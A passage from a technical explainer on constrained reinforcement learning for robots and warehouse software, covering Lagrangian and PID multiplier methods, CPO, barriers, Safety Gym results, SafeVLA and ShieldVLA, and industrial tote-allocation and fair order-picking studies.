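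A designer can test whether the limits can all be met by training a policy with no reward, only to reduce the largest excess over any limit, as a percentage of that limit. If the best policy still breaks a limit, the limits may be impossible to meet together or the search may have failed. It is hard to tell which because, for every kind of limit McMahan considers except one on an expected total, finding a feasible policy is NP-hard even if the policy may randomise. His algorithm is fast because it allows each limit to be exceeded by a small chosen amount. It either finds a policy whose reward is at least that of the best feasible policy or correctly reports that the problem is infeasible. It requires a known model, so it is better suited to a simplified map of the site than to a robot driving among people.

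Engineers use the word "slack" for two opposite changes to a limit. A slack variable $\xi \ge 0$ loosens it:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\xi}\; J_r(\pi) - \kappa\,\xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d + \xi$$

Training can now continue when the limit cannot be met, but $\kappa$ acts as a fixed penalty weight above the limit, and the designer has to choose its value. This is acceptable for dropped cartons if someone has agreed that the limit may be exceeded.

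A safety margin means training to a tighter limit than the real one, such as 3 contacts instead of 4. The margin has to cover chance variation in the training data, differences between the simulator and the floor, and errors in the near-miss ratio. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses a tightened limit to guarantee that the final policy meets the real one. The data needed for this guarantee grows with $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the gap between the limit and what the safest policy achieves. Halving that gap quadruples the data, so a barely feasible limit takes a lot of data to learn.

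### Limits that are too generous

A policy incurs no penalty for additional contacts below the limit. If more contacts allow more deliveries, the best policy will normally use the whole allowance. This is why mode B was chosen over mode A under the limit of 4, even though mode A had only 1 contact. If a site's robots currently make 1 contact per 1,000 hours, introducing a "safety limit" of 4 could quadruple contacts.

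Designers can reduce this problem by keeping a modest penalty on every contact in addition to the limit. They can also tighten the limit step by step and check how each step affects the number of deliveries. A tighter limit doesn't always reduce deliveries, since a policy may find a route that is both faster and safer.

Contacts can also be concentrated in one place. If a fleet of 200 robots has an average limit of 4 contacts per robot per 1,000 hours of operation, all 800 permitted contacts could happen beside the same picking station. A separate limit for each station prevents this. If each shift has a fixed allowance and the policy receives the remaining allowance as an input, it may learn to drive less carefully in the last hour. Counting contacts over the previous ten hours, regardless of when the shift began, removes the end-of-shift deadline.

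### Experiments with stricter limits

Peak limits suit harms where one large event matters more than the total. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual multiplier methods can fail with such limits. In its example, a system can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, and then face the same choice again. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may not exceed 0.4. Among policies with a fixed chance of stopping at each step, the best has a 20 per cent chance and an expected return of 25.7, but the dual problem gives 64.8. The duality gap, which is zero in an ordinary CMDP, is therefore positive here.

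The gap comes from making a fresh random choice at every step. If the system instead chooses once, at the start, continuing forever with probability 0.8 and stopping otherwise, it earns 64.8 with the same expected peak of 0.4. Either way, the peak is 0.5 in 80 per cent of runs, so a limit on the expected peak is not enough for a site where the peak must never exceed 0.4. There, the system would have to stop at once every time and earn 4.

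Their own method trains on whichever is larger, the scaled reward objective or the excess over the peak limit. They tested it on a simulated cart that balances a pole and a simulated running robot, and varied gravity to imitate errors in the simulator. The version trained under varying gravity kept its peak cost within the limit in both tests, and at zero for the cart. However, the cart's limit was loose. The safe zone ended 1 unit from the centre, and outside it the cost equalled the cart's distance from the centre. The limit was 2, so a cart 1.9 units out would have passed.

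*Reach-avoid* problems require the robot to reach its target without entering an unsafe state. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting workers, with probability at least $p$, while using as little battery as possible. A parked robot fails this requirement because it never arrives. But never arriving and hitting someone count as the same kind of failure. At $p = 0.99$, the 1 per cent of failures allowed could all be collisions, so contact with people still needs separate protection.

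Their experiments used simulated vehicles and walking robots, not a warehouse. With $p$ set to 0.5, the method succeeded in 94 per cent of runs on a hopping robot whose actions included 10 per cent random noise. Values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success at moderate cost, while values from 0.8 upwards raised the cost sharply for little gain. The setting therefore did not predict the success rate. One reason is that the method trains on an estimated probability rather than a guaranteed one. The guaranteed lower bound shrinks as the trip gets longer, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it can't exceed 5 per cent for a 300-step trip, even if the robot always succeeds. The researchers correct for this shrinkage, which turns the bound into an estimate.

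Pan and colleagues also found that methods with CVaR or almost-certain limits were too conservative when every step had a cost. But the comparison put those methods at a disadvantage, because they had to keep their worst runs within a limit that Pan and colleagues had set at their own method's average cost.

An algorithm has to look ahead to keep a robot safe at every step, because a robot moving too fast may already be unable to stop in time. Zhang and colleagues limit the predicted discounted cost from each state, and use a limit of 0.1 in all six of their simulated tasks. This rules out an action that would certainly cause a collision within about 100 steps. But it allows an action with a 10 per cent chance of an immediate collision, which is about 90,000 times the average rate that the warehouse limit permits.

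*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts, at each state, future reward and the smallest safety margin the robot will reach. The designer multiplies the safety margin by a factor $K$ to put the two on a comparable scale. The policy trains on the smaller value, so extra reward stops counting once the predicted reward exceeds the scaled margin. In theory any sufficiently large $K$ works, which makes it easier to choose than an exact penalty weight, but in practice a very large $K$ can make training unstable.

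The method was tested in 11 simulated environments, with 1,500 runs in each, against an opponent that tried to force violations. Its average cost never exceeded 0.03, while one multiplier method averaged 153 in its worst environment. A separate safety filter kept the cost at 0.01 or below in 8 of the 11 environments, but earned less reward than the new method in 10. The proof of safety does not cover the neural networks used in these tests, and the method assumes that the robot can observe the full state, which a robot in a crowded aisle cannot do.

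An average cost that rounds to 0.00 over 1,500 runs can still include seven violations. If each run were a 1,000-step warehouse episode, the limit of 4 contacts per 1,000 hours would allow fewer than two contacts across all 1,500. An average also can't distinguish policy X from policy Y. *SB-TRPO* (2025) instead reports the share of episodes with no violation, which does distinguish them.

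## Training a policy under constraints

With its costs and limits in place, a site needs an algorithm that finds a policy to meet them. The most common is the Lagrangian method, named after the multiplier $\lambda$ that it adjusts. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy, normally in simulation, and record every reward and cost.
2. Use the record to estimate the return $J_r$, the cost $J_c$ and the effect of each action on both.
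3. Change the policy a little so that $J_r - \lambda J_c$ rises.
4. Set $\lambda$ to $\max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d))$, where $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is the step size.

Estimating the effect of an action usually requires a *critic*, a neural network that predicts the total future reward or cost from a given state. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the combined score would go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changed. Step 4 keeps the weight from falling below zero because a negative weight would reward the robot for contacts.

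### Running the method by hand

Suppose a robot has two driving modes. Mode A moves 60 totes an hour with 1 contact per 1,000 hours, and mode C moves 100 totes an hour with 6 contacts per 1,000 hours. The limit is 4 contacts per 1,000 hours. Mode C is better when the weight is below 8 and mode A is better when it is above 8. At exactly 8 they tie, and we choose C. We also set $\eta = 1$ and assume that step 3 always finds the better mode.

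| Round | $\lambda$ at the start | Mode | Contacts minus limit | $\lambda$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | C | +2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | C | +2 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | C | +2 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | C | +2 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | A | −3 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | C | +2 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | A | −3 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | C | +2 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | C | +2 | 10 |

Rounds 6 to 10 then repeat forever. The weight swings between 6 and 10, and the robot uses C in three of every five rounds, which gives the same 60–40 mixture, with 4 contacts and 84 totes.

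An engineer who stops training again has either policy A or policy C. To get the 84 totes, the site has to keep both policies and pick one at random for each shift.

A smaller step size keeps the weight closer to 8 but takes longer to get it there. At $\eta = 0.1$ it takes 40 rounds instead of 4, and the robot breaks the limit in all of them. At $\eta = 5$ a round at C takes the weight from 0 to 10, and a round at A would then take it to −5, so it stops at 0. The robot then alternates between the two modes and averages 3.5 contacts and 80 totes. This meets the limit, but the robot moves 4 fewer totes an hour than it could within the limit.

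### Damping the swings

Real training changes a policy gradually, which causes a different kind of swing. Let $p$ be the share of shifts that the policy spends in mode C. It then delivers $60 + 40p$ totes and makes $1 + 5p$ contacts, so its score rises with $p$ at the rate $40 - 5\lambda$, and its contacts exceed the limit by $5p - 3$. If both step sizes are small,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 5\alpha\,(8 - \lambda), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = 5\eta\,(p - 0.6)$$

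where $\alpha$ is the step size for the policy. While the weight is below 8, $p$ keeps rising, even if it has already passed 0.6. While $p$ is above 0.6, the weight keeps rising, even if it has already passed 8. These are the equations of a mass on a spring without friction, so the policy overshoots in both directions and never settles at 0.6.

Stooke and colleagues recognised step 4 as what control engineers call integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error. Their remedy is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard device in industrial machinery. If $\Delta = J_c - d$ is the current excess and $I$ is the accumulated excess, never allowed below zero, the weight becomes

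$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\max(0,\; J_c - J_c^{\text{previous}})\big)$$

The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term, and with $K_P = K_D = 0$ the formula reduces to the ordinary method. The proportional term damps the oscillation, like friction on the spring. In the driving example, this lets the policy settle at $p = 0.6$, so the engineer gets one policy that mixes the modes instead of two that alternate.

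The derivative term responds to rising cost before the robot reaches the limit. Suppose contacts go from 2 to 3.5 in one round and all three constants are 1. The integral term falls by 0.5 because the robot is still under the limit, but the other two terms together add 1.0, so the penalty goes up.

In simulated tasks, the ordinary method overshot or oscillated in most cases, and adding proportional control largely removed both problems. A larger $K_I$ also reduced the oscillations, but it made the weight jump between extremes and lowered the robot's reward. With the proportional term, robots combined high reward with fewer violations over a wide range of $K_I$, so although an engineer has more constants to set, the exact value of each matters less.

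The same researchers also addressed a problem with units. If a team starts counting items instead of totes, with ten items to a tote, every reward becomes ten times larger and so does the right weight, which leaves the old constants far too small. The researchers therefore rescale the cost at each update so that reward and cost influence the policy equally when $\lambda = 1$. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.1 and by 10, learning proceeded almost identically.

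### Alternatives to a moving penalty

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. It uses the latest data to predict how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward that is also predicted to stay within the limit. Suppose the robot uses C on 30 per cent of shifts, and each update can change that share by at most 20 percentage points. The first update raises it to 50 per cent, with 3.5 contacts. A second increase of 20 points would give 4.5 contacts, which is over the limit, so CPO stops at 60 per cent.

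CPO is attractive when violations during training do real damage and the starting policy is already acceptable. But it depends on the accuracy of its predictions, and each update needs a slow search for a step size that works. It also recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update, whereas the Lagrangian method keeps raising the penalty weight while the measured cost is too high.

A *barrier* adds a term to the objective that falls steeply as the policy approaches the limit:

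$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) + m \ln\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big)$$

In the driving example, the policy settles $m/8$ contacts below the limit. With $m = 4$ it makes 3.5 contacts and delivers 80 totes an hour, and with $m = 0.8$ it makes 3.9 and delivers 83.2. A barrier therefore always gives up some reward, though this may be acceptable at a site that wants a safety margin. The more serious problem is that the logarithm is undefined at or above the limit. Stooke and colleagues point out that barrier methods usually assume a policy that is already feasible, which a randomly initialised one may not be. Noise can also push the count over the limit, since a robot that averages 3.5 contacts will sometimes make 5 in a test batch. Barriers work better for limits on quantities the robot can measure precisely, such as energy use, than for limits on rare contacts.

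The simplest alternative is to end the episode as soon as the robot violates a constraint, so that it loses all later reward. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight, but the discount factor determines the size of the penalty. In mode C, with one-second steps and $\gamma = 0.999$, the robot's discounted future deliveries add up to about 28 totes. Making A as good as C takes a penalty of 8,000 totes per contact, so termination would not move the robot out of mode C. If the reward also subtracts points for time or energy, a robot that is doing badly can increase its total reward by crashing early.

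With many constraints, the punishment can instead be too strong. *CaT* (2024), on walking robots, found that learning failed entirely when any violation ended the episode, probably because an untrained robot is always violating some constraint and so has no time to learn. *CaT* avoids this by ending the episode only with some probability after a violation, as *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* does. Strict termination makes sense for events that end the job, such as a robot tipping over, provided that an untrained robot can avoid them for long enough to learn.

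### Safety Gym and later tests

In 2019 Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to compare such methods on equal terms. Its three simulated robots are Point, which slides and turns on a flat surface, Car, which has two driven wheels, and Doggo, which has four legs. Each must reach a series of places, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target. It must also avoid hazards such as forbidden areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at random every episode, so a robot can't just learn one safe route. Safety Gym has 18 constrained environments, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazard.

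The benchmark records the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the average cost per step over all of training. The last measure includes damage done during training, which a test of the finished policy would miss, but it doesn't show whether the cost stayed steady or swung widely around the average.

Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 on the total cost of each 1,000-step episode and trained each method three times in each environment. Two of the methods, PPO and TRPO, are standard algorithms that restrict how far the policy can change in one update, and were trained without information about costs. The results below are relative to PPO, so an excess of 0.5 would mean that a method exceeded the limit by half as much as PPO did.

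| Method | Return | Excess over the limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed at least about 97 per cent of the excess but earned only a quarter to a third of the return. CPO earned far more but left more than half of the excess. The researchers attribute this remaining excess to errors in CPO's approximations. They rate the Lagrangian methods higher because their ranking places every policy that meets the limit above any policy that breaks it. A site that treated the limit as a rough target might reasonably prefer CPO's result.

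They tuned the settings by hand and warn that the scores don't show any method at its best. Stooke and colleagues soon got better combinations of reward and cost on several of the same tasks by adding proportional control, so part of the lost return came from a crude update rule rather than the constraints. Multiplier methods can still fail badly, as one did when Rao and colleagues tested it against an adversary in 2026.

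Doggo was the hardest case. It learned to walk with unconstrained PPO, but PPO with a multiplier achieved practically no return, and TRPO with a multiplier achieved about 5 per cent of unconstrained PPO's return. The researchers concluded that constrained learners could handle navigation but struggled to learn safe walking.

### Legged robots outside the simulator

In later work, *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) trained constrained controllers for several legged robots with different bodies and tested them in simulation and on real terrain. Engineers normally give a walking robot many reward terms, each with a weight to tune. Moving requirements from the reward into constraints left only one reward coefficient to tune. This benefit is separate from safety, and it would interest a warehouse team that spends months tuning weights.

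The robot trained with the method in *CaT* climbed stairs forwards and sideways, walked up a slope and mounted a platform as high as its own base. A version that defined the walking task entirely through constraints also succeeded on every obstacle. Both projects mostly concern constraints on the robot's own body, such as limits on the turning force in its joints. They show that constrained training can produce usable controllers for physical robots, but they do not show that it prevents collisions with people.

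Carrying a load through a gap is closer to warehouse work. In *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lei, Bi and colleagues trained two four-legged robots to carry a pole fixed to both their backs. The robots earned reward for progress and arrival, and incurred cost for collisions and for pulling in opposite directions. They share one limit on cost, and an optimiser searches for the best way to split it between them. The robot with the larger share can take more risks and tends to lead. An existing controller handled the walking, so the constrained policy only had to choose speeds and directions. This avoids the difficulty that made the learners fail with Doggo.

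They compared five methods in simulation, each over 30 runs through a gate 1.5 metres wide.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs that arrived safely | Runs that did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with penalties, shared policy (MAPPO) | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward with penalties, separate policies (HAPPO) | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Constraint, limit split evenly | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Constraint, earlier multi-robot method (MACPO) | 0 | 2 | 28 |
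| Constraint, optimised split | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The reward-only methods did penalise collisions, with a weight of 5 against 10 for arrival. Lei and colleagues report only one set of weights, and a heavier penalty might have prevented many of the collisions. The comparison is therefore good evidence against those weights but weaker evidence against weighted sums in general. MACPO had no collisions because its robots hardly ever got through the gate, so a collision count is not enough on its own to judge a method. The winning method also had no collisions in 30 runs, but its true collision rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

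The physical robots then carried a 1.2-metre pole through a narrower gate, a corridor with a bend and a field of obstacles. Lei and colleagues describe these runs as successes but don't say how many they attempted. The robots got their positions from a motion-capture system, which few warehouses or hospitals could provide throughout a building.

### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to one that had already learned household tasks by imitation. In simulated homes, the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or find one and fetch it. Costs counted collisions and harm to objects unrelated to the task. They compared their method with FLaRe, which trained the same kind of model on task success alone.

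Total cost fell by 83.58 per cent on average, and the success rate rose by 3.85 per cent. The researchers also tested several fixed penalties, and none that kept to the same cost matched the moving multiplier's success rate. When they set impossible tasks, FLaRe's robot collided repeatedly without making progress and averaged a cost of 71.68 per episode, compared with 2.20 for SafeVLA's. This difference matters in a hospital, where a robot will sometimes look for a trolley that someone has taken away.

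The limit was 20 per cent of FLaRe's final cost, or about 2.3 per episode for finding an object, and had no connection to how much damage would be acceptable. SafeVLA met it in ordinary tests, with a cost of 1.85, but changing the colours in the scene raised the cost to 3.1. A policy that satisfies its constraint in the simulator can therefore break it after someone repaints a room.

The choice of training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm, because a constraint can't teach a policy to avoid a danger that the simulator never presents. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the same constraints in simple one-room homes without deliberate hazards, the safety cost for finding an object rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and the success rate fell from 86.5 to 64.5 per cent. That was worse than the result from a version of FLaRe that subtracted safety penalties from the reward.

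The policy also ran on a physical two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles while picking up objects. The evidence consists of videos, which show that the policy can transfer to a physical robot but not how often it works there.

A successor, *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, September 2026), changes where the penalty applies. The usual multiplier makes the policy weigh reward against the penalty everywhere, including in open space. *ShieldVLA* instead trains a critic to predict the worst safety margin the robot will reach from its current situation. If the predicted margin is comfortable, the update uses only the reward. If not, it uses only the safety prediction and pushes the policy towards safer actions. A separate model scores how dangerous each camera image looks, which gives the critic a graded signal.

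Tayal and Nambi ran 200 episodes in each of five simulated environments. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. ShieldVLA's success rate ranged from 32 to 68 per cent and was on average 13 percentage points above SafeVLA's. They report a 57 per cent reduction in cost, but the five reductions in their results average about 48 per cent. In a test with a simulated wheeled robot, they kept the critic and replaced the switch with an ordinary penalty. Success dropped from 54 to 33 per cent and the cost rose slightly, so the switch accounts for much of the gain.

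Replacing the graded danger signal with a plain record of collisions made the same robot safer, lowering its cost from 6.9 to 2.8, but cut its success rate to 31 per cent. A simulated arm showed the same pattern. With no warning before a collision, the policy apparently learned to keep away from obstacles altogether. This supports training on near misses, but it also shows that a graded signal can let the robot take more risks than a plain collision record does.

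None of these policies guarantees safety at any given moment. The critic in ShieldVLA can be wrong, and Tayal and Nambi have not yet tested it on a physical robot. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes SafeVLA on similar grounds, arguing that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and that a robot also needs explicit constraints on its actions while it works.

### Diagnosing a training run

With several constraints, differences in units can make one dominate the others. Suppose a site allows 4 contacts per 1,000 hours and allows the battery to be below its reserve for 1 per cent of that time, or 36,000 seconds. If the robot exceeds both limits by 10 per cent, step 4 with $\eta = 1$ raises the contact weight by 0.4 and the battery weight by 3,600. The policy then learns almost nothing except how to stay charged. Dividing each cost by its own limit fixes this, because both weights then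 rise by 0.1.

Adding all the costs together under one limit, as Ray and colleagues did in their experiments, hides which kinds of violation occurred. A robot could use the whole allowance on broken vases and none on forbidden areas, and the total would be the same as for any other split.

When the weight starts at zero, as in the hand-run example, the ordinary method produces violations early in training. Proofs that the method converges typically require the weight to change more slowly than the policy, which prolongs this phase. This phase is safest in a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains an instruction-following robot inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each action and how likely a collision is. The early collisions are therefore simulated, but training also omits any danger that the video model fails to predict.

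| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The multiplier and the cost swing, with the multiplier lagging behind | The update reacts only to accumulated excess | Whether the average over a full swing meets the limit | Add proportional control, then derivative control if the cost still overshoots. Don't release whichever policy happens to come last |
| The robot refuses to move, or wanders without arriving | The weight is too high, the limit is impossible, or the cost gives no warning before a collision | Arrivals as well as violations; whether a policy trained only to reduce cost can meet the limits | Start from a policy that can already do the task, tighten the limit in stages, and train on near misses |
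| The robot breaks the limit early in training | The weight starts at zero, or the starting policy is unsafe | Cost over the whole of training, not just at the end | Train in simulation, start with a high weight or an acceptable policy, and keep independent safety controls active on any real robot |
| One constraint crowds out another | The costs have very different units, or one limit is impossible and its weight keeps growing | Each cost and each multiplier on its own chart | Divide each cost by its limit, give each its own multiplier, and test whether the limits can all be met together |

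## Three industrial studies of warehouse-wide decisions

The choice between penalties, limits and trade-offs also arises for software that allocates work across a whole warehouse. Three studies, with authors from Amazon or the Dutch warehouse-automation supplier Vanderlande, make this choice differently. The first maximises output under four limits, the second gives a manager a range of finished policies to choose from, and the third adds two measures with fixed weights.

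### Allocating totes under four limits

A warehouse that stores goods in totes gradually fills up with half-empty ones. Workers and robots free up space by moving the contents of one tote (the source) into one or more others (the destinations). Sengupta, Liu and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon trained software to decide which totes to use and where to send them (*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*, 2026).

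The software goes through the storage slots one at a time and makes one decision per simulated minute. It can skip the tote in the slot, or send it to a manual or robot station as either a source or a destination. Its inputs include the tote's contents, the queues at both kinds of station and the number of large totes on the floor. People can handle any item, but manual stations also have other work. Robots have trouble with soft or reflective items, and the software estimates a robot's chance of emptying a tote as one divided by the number of items in it.

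The reward is the number of source totes emptied per hour. Four constraints apply to averages over a ten-day run:

- The floor may hold at most 950 large totes, because of the building's layout.
- The queues must contain at least 0.5 source totes for each destination tote, because too many destination totes cause extra swapping.
- At most 150 totes may queue at the manual stations.
- At most 750 totes may queue at the robot stations.

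Training is a game between two programs, a *learner* and a *regulator*. If $R(\pi)$ is the output of policy $\pi$ and $C_i(\pi)$ is its average for constraint $i$ with limit $d_i$, they compete over

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim D}\Big[R(\pi) + \sum_{i=1}^{4}\lambda_i\,\big(d_i - C_i(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a mixture of policies, and the signs are reversed for the one constraint that sets a minimum. In each round, the regulator sets the four multipliers, and the learner trains a policy to maximise the single reward that those multipliers define. The software then runs the policy to measure all four quantities, and the regulator adjusts the multipliers with the usual update. The multipliers can add up to at most 20,000, so they can't grow forever if the limits are impossible to meet.

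The game lasts 20 rounds. Freund and Schapire showed in 1996 that the average of all the rounds is close to the best solution if the learner finds a nearly optimal policy each round and the regulator does about as well over many rounds as it would have with the best fixed multipliers chosen in hindsight. In practice, using this average means picking one of the 20 policies at random for each run.

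The table compares one policy from the game with six alternatives. The queues follow from the limits and margins that Sengupta and colleagues report.

| Method | Totes emptied per hour | Queue at manual stations (limit 150) | Queue at robot stations (limit 750) | Meets all four limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from the game | 20.52 | 67 | 492 | Yes |
| Hand-written rule | 9.05 | 76 | 58 | Yes |
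| Policy and multipliers updated together | 3.20 | 104 | 27 | Yes |
| Fixed penalties | 7.53 | 367 | 17 | No |
| Fixed weights | 0.00 | 645 | 46 | No |
| Random actions | 9.19 | 183 | 179 | No |
| No constraints | 61.81 | 713 | 6 | No |

Without constraints, the policy sent almost everything to people, probably because they can empty any tote, and the manual queue exceeded its limit by 563 totes. The policy from the game gave most of the work to the robots. The limit on the manual queue therefore changed both who did the work and how much got done.

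The difference between 61.81 and 20.52 is a poor measure of how much output a site loses to the limits. A real site could not achieve the higher figure, because it would have to put the surplus totes somewhere and its manual stations could not absorb that much work.

The comparison with the feasible alternatives is fairer but not very demanding. The policy from the game emptied 2.3 times as many totes as the hand-written rule, but that rule did no better than random actions. The fixed-weight results also don't show that every set of fixed weights would fail. The learner trains on fixed weights within each round, so the successful policy came from one such set. The game's advantage is that it searches for suitable weights automatically.

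The simulator also limits what we can conclude from the results, because it leaves out low-level physical details in both versions of the paper. Sengupta and colleagues call it "abstract" in the first version, from March 2026, and add in the later version that they calibrated it with real operational data. The constraints cover workload and flow, not injury. A queue at a manual station might be short because the software sends less work there, or because the person there is working very fast.

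### When an average hides the violations

A site can meet the limits on average and still far exceed one of them in some runs. Suppose a site used the policy from the game in 88 per cent of its ten-day runs and the unconstrained policy in the other 12 per cent. Based on the figures in the table, it would empty about 25.5 totes an hour, with an average manual queue of 144. It would meet all four limits on average and produce more than it would with the policy from the game alone. But in about one run in eight, 713 totes would be waiting at stations meant to hold 150.

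Sengupta and colleagues call this *error cancellation*. In their example, a system has a safe region in the middle and danger on both sides. If one policy always goes left and another always goes right, a mixture of the two is in the middle on average, although neither policy is ever safe.

To find a single policy, they change the score so that only violations count:

$$L(D,\lambda) = R(D) - \lambda\,\max\!\Big(0,\; \max_i\,\big(C_i(D) - d_i\big)\Big)$$

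The software scores each policy separately with this formula, which gives a policy no benefit for staying far below a limit, so one policy can't offset another's violations. It then keeps the policy with the best score. Sengupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this score is at least $L^\ast - (\nu + 2\varepsilon + J)$, where $L^\ast$ is the value of the game, $\nu$ is how far the mixture is from the solution, $\varepsilon$ is the error in measuring each policy, and $J$ is the difference between the mixture's score and the average score of its members. $J$ is large when violations cancel out in the mixture, which weakens the guarantee in the cases where the site most needs it.

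The theorem also guarantees only a good score, and a policy with a good score can still break the limits. In the invented driving example, mode C moves 100 totes an hour but exceeds the contact limit by 2. With a multiplier of 8, it scores $100 - 8 \times 2 = 84$, the same as the best mixture. An engineer therefore has to check every limit directly.

In the experiments, this check was usually enough. All 20 repetitions of the training produced policies that met all four limits, and the number of these policies kept growing over the rounds. The researchers tested each policy over 20 simulated episodes. Under their theorem, measuring the score to within a tenth of the largest possible return, with 95 per cent confidence and a multiplier of 1, would take about 3,000 episodes per policy. That is a worst-case figure, but a policy picked as the best of 20 may owe part of its result to luck, so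 the site should test it again on new episodes. Sengupta and colleagues suggest a controlled pilot before full use, and slightly tighter limits in training if the site must meet the real ones exactly.

Violations can also cancel out within one policy. The limit of 150 applies to the average over ten days, so a policy that had 300 totes waiting a fifth of the time and 20 the rest of the time would pass with an average of 76. The new score doesn't prevent this because it uses only each policy's total. Protecting the busiest hours requires a limit on the peak queue.

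### Sharing heavy work between pickers

Two years earlier, *Learning Efficient and Fair Policies for Uncertainty-Aware Collaborative Human-Robot Order Picking* (Smit, Bukhsh and colleagues, 2024) treated human workload as a second objective instead of a constraint. The researchers come from Eindhoven University of Technology and Vanderlande. In their warehouse, mobile robots drive to the shelves and wait for a human picker to load them. Whenever a picker becomes free, the software decides where they should walk next.

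Their example is a supermarket warehouse, where a box of crisps may weigh a kilogram and a pack of drinks fifteen. If the software optimizes only for speed, one person may end up lifting far more than another. The researchers measure efficiency by the time taken to complete all orders, and fairness by the standard deviation of the total kilograms each picker lifts. The standard deviation describes a whole shift, but a learning algorithm needs a reward at every step. They therefore reward each decision by how much it lowers the standard deviation, and these changes add up to the final value.

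The training method produces an approximate Pareto frontier. It starts by training six policies, each with different weights on speed and fairness. It then predicts which combination of policy and weights would improve the frontier most, trains that combination further, and repeats.

The simulator includes random walking speeds, delays when robots overtake each other, and an interruption about once every 50 picks. The average simulated pick takes 11.3 seconds, compared with 12.3 in the company's data. The small warehouse has 10 pickers and 25 robots, and the large one has 30 pickers and 90 robots. Each result below is an average over 100 simulated runs.

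| Policy | Small: time (seconds) | Small: spread of workload (kg) | Large: time (seconds) | Large: spread of workload (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderlande's current rule | 10,087 | 442 | 9,569 | 472 |
| Nearest available robot | 10,619 | 278 | 9,823 | 253 |
| Trained only for speed | 8,586 | 308 | 6,540 | 228 |
| Compromise from the frontier | 9,164 | 66 | 8,296 | 76 |
| Trained only for fairness | 19,962 | 61 | 21,525 | 51 |

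In the small warehouse, the compromise takes 6.7 per cent longer than the fastest policy and reduces the spread by 78.6 per cent. It also beats Vanderlande's rule on both measures. Fairness adds more time in the large warehouse, where the compromise takes 27 per cent longer than the fastest policy, so a manager who had seen only the small warehouse's results would have underestimated the slowdown.

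The frontier also depends on how well its policies were trained. When Smit and colleagues tested the small-warehouse policies in a medium-sized warehouse, those policies beat all the frontier policies trained there. One of them finished in 8,578 seconds with a spread of 69 kilograms. The medium warehouse's own frontier had therefore overstated how much extra time fairness requires.

A more basic problem is that the spread doesn't measure how hard anyone works. The total weight of the orders is fixed, so finishing sooner means lifting more per hour. In the large warehouse, the fastest policy increases the weight the average picker lifts per hour by 46 per cent compared with Vanderlande's rule, and the compromise increases it by 15 per cent. A policy could score perfectly on fairness while overworking everyone equally, which is a serious omission given the evidence that injuries rise with pace.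 Equal loads may also be unfair, since a load that suits one picker could hurt another.

*Human Aspects in Collaborative Order Picking* describes a system that accounts for strain more directly, by estimating workers' stress from sensor data and including stress and recovery in the robots' reward. The robots assign short breaks as well as orders. The system reduced the time workers spent under stress by up to 50 per cent compared with the benchmark policies, with similar efficiency. But stress is still one term in a weighted reward, so enough extra output could outweigh it.

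Smit and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Vanderlande was implementing their method. Kasper Hendriks, one of the Vanderlande authors, and Luca Begnardi of Eindhoven list an "industrial scale solution" among the topics in their slides *Collaborative picking guided by DRL*. The project therefore appears to have moved beyond the original study. The figures above all come from simulation, so they don't show how the method performs with real pickers.

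### Controlling the labelling line from old records

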